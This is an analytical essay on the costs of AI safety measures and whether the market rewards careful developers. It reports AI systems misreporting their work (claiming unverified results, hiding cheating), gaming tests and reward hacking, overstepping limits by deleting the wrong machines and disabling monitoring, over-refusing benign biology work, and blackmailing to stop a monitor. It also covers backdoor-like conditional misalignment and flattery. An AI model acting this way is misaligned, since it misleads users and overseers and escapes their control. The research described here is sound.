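These costs seem to rise in steps. A model that can break into well-protected systems needs a stronger container than one that cannot, so each new level of capability may require another round of work. Much of that work only has to be done once, because later models can train in the same container until they need a stronger one.

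Only part of this spending is an alignment tax, because even a careless developer wants to stop competitors from stealing its model. The tax is what a careful developer spends beyond that, for example on monitoring its own agents or delaying their internal use. Nobody has published a breakdown of this spending.

### Features withheld at release

A developer can also make a dangerous model safer by limiting which of its capabilities customers can use. The alignment cost is the share of legitimate work that customers must do with a weaker model or can't do at all.

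Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. When a classifier detected one, the system passed it to a less capable Claude model. The safeguards also cover cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* describes them as deliberately conservative and warns that harmless technical work sometimes triggers them. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that the system switched models on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity.

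Anthropic then rewrote the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this reduced biology-related switches by about 85% in the company's tests. Fable 5 could now help with symptoms, laboratory results and ordinary teaching, but still not with professional biological research or drug development. Anthropic said that waiting for better classifiers would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months. It accepted worse performance in one market to release the model sooner in all the others.

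OpenAI likewise initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities. It warned other users that its checks might interrupt legitimate work, including long-running tasks with no obvious link to cybersecurity.

Fable 5's restrictions suggest that the cost of restricting a model rises suddenly and then falls gradually. When a model gains a dangerous ability, the developer has to block a broad area, which it can narrow as its classifiers improve. The next dangerous ability starts the process again. Most of this cost comes from preventing misuse, so it does not directly make the next model worse, although lost sales could leave less money to build it.

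### Why a better-behaved model can be harder to trust

On average, Astra behaves better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In the simulation with 54,000 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as they flagged GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, built from the cybersecurity tasks in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of runs and Astra in none.

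One might expect a developer to need less testing as such numbers improve. But a developer that fears a rare disaster needs to know whether the remaining failures are rare enough, and, as with comprehension audits, this takes more checks the rarer they are. Suppose a model causes a serious failure in a fraction $p$ of tasks, and the tests detect a fraction $c$ of those failures. The chance of detecting nothing in $n$ independent tasks is $(1-pc)^n$. For this to be no more than 5%, $n$ has to be about

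$$\frac{3}{pc}.$$

If the tests catch every failure, a developer needs about 3,000 clean runs to be reasonably confident that a model's failure rate is below one in 1,000. For a rate below one in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 clean runs, which at eight hours each is 2.4 million hours of agent work. A more capable model may well need to meet the stricter standard, because it does more tasks and can cause more damage in each.

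Poorer detection makes this worse. If the tests catch only half of all failures, the number of runs doubles. It can also make a model look better than it is. Consider two models that each complete 10,000 tasks:

| | Failures | Detection rate | Failures detected | Failures missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 20 | 90% | 18 | 2 |
| Newer model | 10 | 50% | 5 | 5 |

In this invented example, the newer model fails half as often and the developer sees 72% fewer failures, but the number of unnoticed failures rises from two to five. Nobody knows whether Astra resembles the newer model. *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* expresses concern about this combination of better average behaviour and lower monitorability.

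A developer can find rare failures more often by creating situations that tempt the model to misbehave, as OpenAI did with its cybersecurity test, than by waiting for them to turn up in random tasks. This works only if the model doesn't recognise the temptation as a test. If it always does, $c$ is effectively zero, and more runs of the same test won't help.

Better alignment also leaves researchers with fewer examples of misbehaviour to learn from. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that when models misbehave less often in tests, it becomes harder to measure whether monitors would catch them. Researchers can instead test whether a monitor can identify harmless behaviour, such as which theorem a model used to solve a problem. They don't yet know whether success on these tests predicts success at catching real misbehaviour.

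### The costs compared

Premise 3 fails for the safeguards that researchers have measured best, but those mostly prevent misuse. The costs that most directly affect what a successor inherits are harder to measure, and at least two of them seem to be growing. The confidence ratings below refer to the direction of each trend, because several costs have no good size estimates.

| Cost | Unit | Mainly prevents | Trend as models improve | Main evidence | Confidence |
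|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability lost in training | Points lost on general tests | Misuse in most studies, sometimes misalignment | Shrinking as methods improve | Experiments from 2021 to 2026, mostly on open models | Moderate |
| Misuse classifiers | Extra compute and false refusals | Misuse | Shrinking for each check, but with more areas to check | Anthropic's fall from 23.7% to about 1% extra compute | High for the cost of each check |
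| Monitoring for misalignment | Extra compute per task | Misalignment | Possibly steady | OpenAI's "significant" cost, with no figure | Low |
| Testing | Compute, staff time and calendar time for a given confidence | Both | Growing | Saturated tests, evaluation awareness and the arithmetic of rare failures | Moderate |
| Methods forgone | Efficiency or capability given up for readable reasoning | Misalignment | Probably growing | Guan and colleagues' experiment and Astra's lower monitorability | Low |
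| Security | Engineering work and paused experiments | Both | Rising in steps | OpenAI's stricter controls for Astra | Moderate |
| Features withheld | Share of legitimate requests that the best model does not serve | Misuse | Rising with each new danger, then falling | Fable 5's biology restrictions and their later reduction | Moderate |

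## When alignment makes a system more capable

Premise 4 of the argument is that care brings no offsetting gain in capability or sales. One reply is that a system gets more useful work done when it does what its users intend, so alignment contributes to capability. If a model can write a working program but tampers with the tests instead, its user gets no benefit from that skill.

People who give this reply may be making any of three claims:

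- The weak version is that some alignment methods also improve products.
- The middle version is that an unaligned research assistant wastes or corrupts research, so a careful lineage makes more real progress with the same computing power.
- The strong version is that the best route to capability runs through alignment, so a developer that neglects alignment will end up with weaker models.

### Methods that every laboratory adopted

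The usual example of the weak version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which uses people's ratings as the scores. Ouyang and colleagues used it to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to answers from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even though the training lowered scores on some public tests.

AE Studio's *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* argues that the leading laboratories use RLHF because they could not compete without it, whether or not they care about alignment. It lists ten later papers in which methods associated with safety improved performance. In one, models that learned to criticise wrong solutions matched the mathematical ability of models trained with about 140 times as much computing power. AE Studio has an interest in the conclusion because it does alignment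 research and wants governments to fund more of it, but it concedes that not every technique brings enough benefit to justify the resources it uses.

The weakest premise is that these product gains come from the part of alignment that prevents harm. A commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* pointed out that RLHF usually rewards answers for being both helpful and harmless. He expected that a model rewarded only for helpfulness would, if anything, be more capable. On this view, the product gains come from rewarding helpfulness, and rewarding harmlessness still imposes an alignment tax.

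The weak version is true, but it gives a careful developer little advantage over its rivals, because they use RLHF too, for commercial reasons.

### When the research assistant cheats

The middle version gives the careful developer an advantage over a careless rival. Research builds on earlier results, so if a model reports a result it never obtained, people and other models may waste weeks on it before anyone finds out.

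Models do sometimes behave this way. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every coding model tested tried to obtain answers instead of working them out, mostly on the hardest problems. OpenAI gives examples from its staff's use of GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, the model edited a research draft to say that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it had not. In another, it could not find three virtual machines that a user wanted to delete, so it cleared out three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work.

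Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes how this can waste a user's time. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, had several copies of a model try different ways of improving a score and then asked a model to combine them. One approach had got its high score by blatantly cheating. The model that combined them admitted this as soon as he asked, but it hadn't told him earlier, and he had already spent time refining the combined version. He often found that a project had gone much worse than the model's reports suggested.

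This is one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and he says his unusually long and difficult tasks probably make such behaviour more common. In the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* on the forum LessWrong, an AI lab employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" pushed back somewhat but did not dispute any particular claim. Nobody seems to have measured how much time ordinary users lose to models' cheating.

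### Three time horizons for one model

Cheating also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model completes half the time. METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

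METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test or used a strategy that the task did not allow. On one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden code that gave away the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and its result depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

| How METR scored cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
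|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of the same length, solves three honestly, fails three honestly and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards those four attempts, and 70% if they count as successes. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so under these three rules it falls below, at and above the length of these tasks, respectively. If success declines only slowly as tasks get longer, a modest change in the success rate can change the time horizon a lot.

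METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly had it been unable to cheat. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The figure of more than 270 hours is far outside the range the tasks can measure reliably. METR also believes the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art.

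For a customer, the most relevant of the three numbers is 11.3 hours, because it counts only work that the model did within the rules. Transformer notes that this is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's figure and lower than Claude Mythos's. A model with impressive raw scores can therefore be no more useful to its users than a rival. But nobody knows how many of the tasks an honest GPT-5.6 Sol would have solved, so the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours doesn't measure how much productivity better alignment would recover.

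### How much cheating would offset the cost of care

The middle version needs the rival to lose more to bad research than the careful developer spends on preventing it. Suppose a share $h$ of the rival's research results are false, and each false result also ruins $m$ later results that depend on it. The useful share of its research is then

$$1 - h(1+m).$$

In an earlier example, the careful lineage worked at 80% of its rival's speed. If it avoids every false result, it makes as much real progress as the rival when $h(1+m)$ is 0.2, for example if one in 20 of the rival's results is false and each false result ruins three others.

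OpenAI measured a much lower rate of serious misbehaviour. When it simulated its employees' coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took an action that a reasonable user would strongly object to in about one task in 400, according to Transformer. If every such action were a false research result, each would have to ruin 79 other results to set the rival back as much as a 20% handicap would. But the rate leaves out the milder exaggeration that Greenblatt describes, which may well waste more time.

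The premise most likely to be false is that a careless rival would tolerate the faults that slow its research. It has a strong incentive to fix them, and it can focus on tasks where it can easily check whether the fixes worked. Greenblatt expects misalignment to slow safety research more than capabilities research, because safety research is harder to check. If so, a rival that skips most safety research would lose less to cheating by its models than a careful developer would. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol significantly accelerated its development work despite the problems its monitors found.

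The middle version gives a careful developer some advantage, but on the available evidence it looks too small to make up for a 20% handicap, unless models produce false results that nobody notices for a long time.

### Whether capability has to run through alignment

The case for the strong version starts with the fact that models are best at tasks that can be checked automatically, while much of the most valuable work, such as choosing a research direction, cannot be. To train a model to do that work well, a developer has to get it to pursue what people want even when they cannot easily judge the result. That is a large part of the alignment problem, so the developer that solves it should also get the best research assistant.

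Some evidence is consistent with the idea that alignment makes a system more capable. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and never exploited a loophole, while GPT-4o completed 79.5% and exploited one 0.9% of the time. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploitation rate, at 13.9%. *EvilGenie* (2025) likewise found less reward hacking in Anthropic's more capable reasoning models. But Anthropic may have worked on skill and honesty at the same time, in which case neither caused the other. And GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, is close to the frontier yet cheats a lot.

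The strong version also assumes that no other route is as good, but Greenblatt describes two that might be. A developer could collect enough high-quality training data for the particular tasks that matter to capabilities research, or make models so good at raising easily checked scores that their other weaknesses hardly matter. Neither would help much with alignment research. A general method for getting models to extend good behaviour to new tasks might help with both kinds of research, but Greenblatt expects it to do little by default against a scheming model.

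Whether alignment makes a system more capable also depends on what counts as alignment. One of AE Studio's ten examples is a technique in which a model repeatedly combines and refines its own answers to planning problems. A rival with no interest in safety would use it just as readily. *What just happened?* claims that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic bent the whole idea of alignment research towards boosting capabilities. If every method that makes a model more useful counts as alignment, the strong version is true by definition, and a developer can no longer use it to judge whether a model is safe enough to help build its successor.

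### Faults that customers don't see

All three versions face the objection that commercial pressure leads developers to fix only the faults people notice. A customer who gives a model 10,000 tasks a year will encounter a one-in-400 fault about 25 times and probably complain. The same customer has only a 1% chance of encountering a one-in-a-million fault, even a catastrophic one. Other faults appear only when the model's input suggests nobody is watching, or cause damage a generation later, when a successor has learned from corrupted research.

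OpenAI's results for GPT-5.6 Sol are consistent with this. In simulated ChatGPT conversations, it misrepresented how much work it had completed about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. In simulated coding work inside the company, it took seriously objectionable actions, such as disabling monitoring systems or uploading sensitive data to unapproved services, more often than GPT-5.5. The absolute rates were low, and the two simulations covered different kinds of work, so the results do not prove that reducing a common complaint made a rare danger worse.

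Training can also remove the signs of a fault without removing the fault. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, which might have learned to evade detection. Transformer describes a similar ambiguity in tests by Apollo Research, another evaluator, where GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned much less often than GPT-5.5 that it was being tested. The model had either noticed less or stopped writing down what it noticed.

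Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, deliberately produced hidden faults of this kind. They trained GPT-4o on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of standard test questions. When the researchers asked for answers in a format that resembled the code, the figure rose to 25%. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code alone, then tried to repair them with up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The repaired models could pass the standard tests but still misbehaved when a question contained cues from the earlier training.

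Such a fault does not necessarily come with a drop in ability. Dubiński and colleagues trained another copy of GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It was as accurate as the original on a general test of truthfulness, and it gave misaligned answers only to questions about fish or the sea. These experiments were small and artificial, but they show that a model can become less aligned without losing any ability that customers would miss.

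### When fixing a visible fault prevents a hidden one

The best answer to this objection is that visible and hidden faults can have the same cause. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), repeated training against an imperfect scoring procedure can turn a local shortcut into a general habit of pursuing whatever the evaluator rewards. A developer with purely commercial reasons for stopping its models from cheating on coding tasks might therefore prevent worse behaviour too.

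In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained Llama 3.3, an open model, on 103 coding problems with faulty tests that let it earn a reward by cheating. In the runs where it learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated situations, including one where it could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system. This change did not appear in runs where the model never learned to cheat or where the researchers had closed the loopholes. Closing loopholes in training is therefore good for both the product and safety.

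But a developer can break the link between learning to cheat and becoming broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny told some models during training that cheating was acceptable in this case, a method called inoculation prompting. These models still learned to cheat, but did not become broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues found that this method can leave hidden triggers, although it leaves fewer when the model learns from its own answers or from examples that include reasoning.

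In another set of runs, Jose and Stastny tried to prepare the model beforehand with about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view in debate. After it learned to cheat, however, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 on misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not seen the documents. A developer relying on the model's statements about cheating would have expected the documents to lower its scores.

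Common causes therefore extend commercial pressure to some hidden faults, but probably not to all of them. Greenblatt gives a 70% chance that the specific problems he saw will be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks equally demanding for the models of that time. He thinks similar problems will very likely persist where even experts often disagree about whether the work is good. The table gives a rough judgement of where the main safety properties fall:

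| Safety property | When users notice its absence | Commercial reason to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions and finishing the task | Almost immediately | Strong |
| Reporting checkable results honestly | When they run the check | Strong |
| Staying within the user's permissions | Often only after some damage | Moderate, and weaker for rare failures |
| Honest work on questions that experts find hard to judge | Months later, if ever | Weak |
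| Good behaviour in rare or unfamiliar situations | When such a situation arises | Weak |
| Reasoning that a monitor can read | Rarely, since mainly the developer uses it | Weak |
| Having no hidden goals, and not underperforming on purpose | Possibly not until a disaster | Very weak |

A self-correcting lineage depends heavily on the properties in the lower half of the table, because its models have to judge the alignment of their successors. These are also the properties that RLHF and customer complaints don't help much with.

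### Alignment windfalls

Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, argued in February 2024 that researchers should look for "alignment windfalls", which are investments that a company expects both to help align very powerful AI and to raise its profits within 3 to 12 months. Elicit's example is splitting a hard question into small steps that people can inspect. Its customers stake their reputations on the answers, so they want the same transparency that makes the system easier to supervise.

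Alignment methods that also improve capability make the world safer, because even a developer that doesn't care about safety has a reason to adopt them. For the same reason, they rarely help a careful developer keep up with its rivals. Once everyone uses the profitable methods, only the unprofitable work still distinguishes the careful developer, and premise 4 is true of that work almost by definition.

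An alignment technique that also makes a system more capable gives its developer an advantage only while rivals don't know about it or don't believe it works. A careful developer might discover one first and keep it secret, but then other laboratories' models would stay less safe for longer. A careful developer might also benefit from planning more than 12 months ahead. Finding the false results in a model's research may take more effort than it saves this year but still be worthwhile two generations later, if by then models do most of the research and few people can tell which of their earlier results were real.

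## Whether customers reward careful developers

Customers might pay more for a carefully developed model even if the care doesn't make it more capable. In the prospectus for its November 2026 stock-market flotation, Anthropic calls reliable, trustworthy and secure AI a collective responsibility and says it believes "that the market will reward it" (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). In the same prospectus, the company describes the returns on its safety spending as unclear.

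Under premise 4, any such reward is too small to make up for the cost of care.

### What a buyer might pay for

Business customers may judge a model's reliability by whether it is available when they need it, and a model with hidden goals can be as available as an aligned one. Anthropic's service was up 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April 2026, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry is running out of compute*, while established cloud providers typically manage 99.99%. Over 90 days, that is about 23 hours of downtime compared with 13 minutes. David Hsu, the founder of the software company Retool, preferred Claude Opus 4.6 but moved to OpenAI because Anthropic's service kept going down.

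A reliable model can also be one that does the task it receives and admits when it has failed. This overlaps heavily with alignment. The other things that customers might pay for overlap with it less:

| What the customer wants | What it involves | Overlap with alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | The service is available | None |
| Dependable work | The model finishes tasks and reports failures honestly | Large, for faults the customer can notice |
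| Security | The model protects confidential data and ignores malicious instructions hidden in documents | Partial |
| Predictable refusals | The model declines the same few requests every time | Small, since most refusals prevent misuse |
| Legal cover | The developer pays if the model causes a loss | Indirect, through the developer's wish to avoid paying |
| Trust in the developer | The company keeps its word on prices, data and future plans | Small |

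A customer's security requirements can conflict with a developer's safety practices. A developer that looks for misuse or misaligned behaviour has to keep some record of what its models do, and a customer with confidential data may object to that.

Trust in a developer often depends on business conduct unrelated to safety. Hindustan Times' *A Backlash Against Anthropic Is Brewing in Silicon Valley* describes startup founders and software executives who began turning to cheaper models after Anthropic released tools that competed with other companies' products. Some saw Claude Design as a direct competitor to Figma, an Anthropic partner. Researchers also complained about a safeguard that kept a powerful Anthropic model from answering questions about AI research.

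People kept buying despite these complaints. The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap* cites a report that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown fivefold in five months, to nearly \$50 billion.

### Paying for quality that nobody can see

A customer who wants a well-aligned model still has to be able to identify one. The economist George Akerlof described this kind of problem in the used-car market in 1970. If buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, they will pay only an average price, which discourages the owners of good cars from selling.

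Suppose a careless model is worth \$100 a month to a customer, and a careful one is worth \$110 because it avoids an average of \$10 in damage from faults discovered much later. The careless model costs \$80 a month to provide and the careful one \$86. If customers can tell them apart and pay what each is worth, the careful developer earns \$24 a month per customer and the careless one \$20.

If customers can't tell careful models from careless ones, and half of the models on sale are careful, they will pay at most \$105 for either. The careful developer now earns \$19 and the careless one \$25. Any careful developer can gain \$6 by dropping its care. If they all do so, the price falls to \$100, each earns \$20, and nobody provides the extra care that customers would have been willing to pay for.

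Many real customers know less than this example assumes. In a September survey reported in VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), 27% of the enterprises that answered could not confidently say which of their models had open weights. Only 10% had a figure for the return on their AI infrastructure that their finance team had reviewed. A company that is unsure which of its models have open weights is unlikely to compare how well they are aligned.

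Published audits could help. Anthropic has begun giving outside evaluators access to its internal systems, and the industry analyst Patience (2026), in *Patience on AI*, argues that the resulting reports should be released even if they are unflattering. But auditors can only report what they can measure. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Anthropic warns that its own ability to measure alignment may decline as models get better at concealing their objectives.

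A developer that has to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it, whether or not customers can recognise a careful model. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* notes that Anthropic expects it could face lawsuits over harm its models cause. However, a company's owners cannot lose more than the company is worth, which for Anthropic was perhaps \$1.5 trillion in October. Suppose a disaster that would do \$10 trillion of damage has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The expected damage is \$10 billion, but the owners' expected loss is at most \$1.5 billion. Liability would therefore give them no financial reason to spend more than \$1.5 billion on preventing the disaster, although society would benefit if they spent several times as much.

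Insurers could reward care by inspecting developers and charging the careful ones less. This might work for ordinary losses, such as when a model deletes a customer's files. But Anthropic's prospectus warns that a catastrophe could cause more damage than any single insurer, or perhaps even the whole industry, could cover.

That leaves incidents, which reveal a fault after the harm is done. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. If customers had responded by moving to developers with a reputation for care, Anthropic should have benefited. But its growth slowed in the third quarter, and thezvi judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had struggled relative to OpenAI. One quarter is weak evidence, since large customers may take longer to change suppliers. Anthropic had also published a report on unintended actions by its own models, so customers may have seen little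 difference between the two companies.

An incident may also hurt developers that had nothing to do with it. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation. A careful developer would then lose sales because of a careless rival's mistake, when it should gain them.

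### Why businesses bought Claude

Anthropic's success with businesses is the most obvious evidence that customers reward care. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of enterprise spending on API access, which lets a company's own software call a model, rose from 40% to 55% in a year. OpenAI's share rose from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. SaaStr's *Who's winning enterprise AI now* summarises a survey of about 500 respondents by Enterprise Technology Research (ETR), which found that the share of companies using Claude and planning to continue rose from 21% to 48% in twelve months.

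Menlo Ventures invests in Anthropic. An earlier survey by the venture capital firm a16z, which has invested in OpenAI, found that OpenAI led with about 56% of spending on AI models. The surveys cover different dates and kinds of spending, so both results could be right, but neither firm is a neutral source for the exact shares.

Menlo Ventures and a16z both attribute Anthropic's gains mainly to what its models can do. Menlo Ventures writes that "money follows capability". According to a16z's *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, 75% of Anthropic's customers were using Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, then its most advanced models, in production, and coding accounted for a large part of its growth. ETR also attributes much of Anthropic's gains to coding assistants.

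The timing of Anthropic's sales suggests that customers respond more to particular models than to the company's care. Anthropic has had a reputation for taking safety seriously since its founding in 2021, but more than 80% of its revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Revenue growth then fell from about 147% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third, and the company's reputation for care is very unlikely to have changed that quickly. thezvi attributes the slowdown mostly to the products: people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5, OpenAI's Astra was impressive, and some customers had problems with how long Anthropic keeps data from Fable. He expects Opus 5.5 to restore the company's growth.

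Reputation might still help a developer get shortlisted by customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that more than a third of companies in the a16z survey preferred proprietary models. Their technology chiefs cited faster improvement, a shortage of in-house experts, and data security. Trust in frontier laboratories had also grown significantly over two years. But this trust extended to both OpenAI and Anthropic, so it gave neither much of an advantage over the other.

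Coding performance and alignment partly overlap as explanations, since a model that tampers with tests is a bad programmer. Menlo Ventures argues that spending concentrates on coding and chatbots partly because customers can verify the results. Some of Anthropic's coding revenue could therefore be a reward for alignment, but only for alignment that shows up in working code. Nobody seems to have measured that kind of alignment separately from raw skill.

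Total revenue is an even weaker guide to what customers value. Menlo Ventures estimates that enterprise spending on using AI grew more than fivefold in a year, so a developer could grow fast without becoming more attractive than its rivals. And about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from two customers.

### Competition from cheaper models

Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so many companies can sell access to the same model and compete on price. ETR surveyed 200 companies in September 2026 and found that open-weight models handled more than a third of their tokens, the fragments of text that developers count to measure use. Bloomberg Opinion reported that the share had been 23% a year earlier and that the companies expected it to reach 41% within another year.

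Other measures show a change in the same direction but differ widely on its size. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) uses data from Vercel, whose gateway connects software to many models. Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) gives figures from the data company Databricks. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) reports what customers of Ramp, which tracks business spending, pay for.

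| Data from | What it counts | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETR | Open-weight share of tokens | 23% (2025) | Over a third (September 2026) |
| Databricks | Open-weight share of tokens | 7.3% (July 2026) | 30.9% (November 2026) |
| Vercel | Open-weight share of tokens | 11% (April 2026) | 62% (22 August 2026) |
| Menlo Ventures | Open-source share of usage | 11% (2025) | 19% (2026) |
| Ramp | Share of AI-buying businesses that pay for platforms serving open models | 4.5% (January 2026) | 6.1% (July 2026) |

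A few heavy users can greatly change market shares measured in tokens. Blake cites a 281-fold difference in spending between the median enterprise user and one at the 99th percentile. Ramp counts businesses rather than tokens, which may be one reason its figures change so little.

Token shares also exaggerate how much spending has moved to open models. Menlo Ventures puts open-source models at 19% of usage but only 4% of spending. If both figures describe the same customers, they pay about 5.6 times as much per unit of use for closed models. Many companies may be sending easy, repetitive work to cheap models and keeping expensive ones for hard problems. On Vercel, Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending in August, although open models processed more than half of the text.

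Open-weight competition can hurt a careful developer even if few of its customers leave. As Patience points out, open-weight models don't need to win market share to set the price. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, after a fivefold cut by OpenAI in July. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin for the third quarter was 11%. If prices fell by another 20% while costs and sales volumes stayed the same, the margin would fall to about -11%. In practice, lower prices usually increase use, and computing costs per answer may fall too. But a developer with thin margins has less money for checks that its customers can't see.

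Falling behind would make it harder for a careful developer to charge more than its rivals. Yeni Şafak cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that open models trail closed ones by only about four months. A careful developer four months behind the best closed models would be selling models about as capable as the best open ones, which can be much cheaper. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, offers its Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. At that price difference, the careful developer would have to persuade customers to pay double for its care alone.

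The shift to open-weight models is mixed evidence about how much businesses care about safety. Price is becoming more important to them. The share of enterprises in VentureBeat's survey that named the cost of tokens as a factor in choosing infrastructure rose from 11% in August to 23% in September. AI executives say that some open-weight models lack the safeguards of leading American ones, though executives at closed laboratories have an interest in saying so. But companies also choose open-weight models for reasons of security and trust, though not alignment. They want control, and more certainty that nobody will use their data to train a competing product.

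### When care costs sales

Customers sometimes object to a developer's caution. In September 2026, Hornstein reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the two companies' pledges to slow the pace of AI development had unsettled some startups that use their models. This reaction would make sense for a company that builds its product on someone else's model, because each upgrade improves the product at little cost. Anthropic says in its prospectus that new models drive customer usage and therefore revenue, and it describes a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases as inherent to staying at the frontier. It released a new version of Opus ten days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published his essay in favour of pacing.

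The US government objected when Anthropic refused to let it use the company's models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had directed all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Defense Department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that, whoever wins, other customers might delay purchases, buy elsewhere or demand extra contractual protection. The limits concern misuse, so the dispute provides little evidence about demand for alignment, but it does show that one very large customer can punish a developer for its principles.

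Customers can also reward a developer for a fault in its model, such as flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues compared advice from 11 models with advice from people and found the models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. People who received flattering answers became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They still rated those answers as better, trusted the model more, and were more willing to use it again. The participants were not choosing a product to pay for, and some might have tired of the flattery after a few months. But a developer that used these ratings to judge its model would have trained it to flatter.

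In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. Early trials had suggested that users liked it, although some expert testers felt it was slightly off. Complaints and public ridicule followed, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. So consumers do object to flattery when it is obvious enough.

OpenAI then removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August, when it introduced GPT-5, and restored it for paying customers within days because so many people missed it. They may have missed its warmth or just its familiarity, so this is weaker evidence of a taste for flattery than the experiments are. But it shows that customers can become attached to a model for reasons that have little to do with how capable or well aligned it is.

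### Models that customers never use

Customers seem to pay well for capability and something for dependable work, data security and uptime. Of these, only dependable work has much to do with alignment, and there is no clear sign that customers pay more for models without hidden faults. Premise 4 is too strong if it means that customers never pay for care, but it looks about right for the checks that matter most to a lineage.

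The reward is weaker still for models that a developer uses only internally. Customers cannot compare the unreleased models that Anthropic's staff use in their research, or refuse to buy them. Internal models benefit when they share training with a product, because a developer that teaches its public model to report failed tests will probably use the same method on its internal ones. But commercial pressure gives the developer no reason to check whether an internal model distorts research data that customers will never see.

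A laboratory has its own reason to care about such faults, because they could damage its research and pass to later models. Anthropic's prospectus says that flaws passed on in this way could be difficult to detect or fix. Like its customers, the laboratory would pay for a model without hidden faults but may not be able to tell whether it has one.

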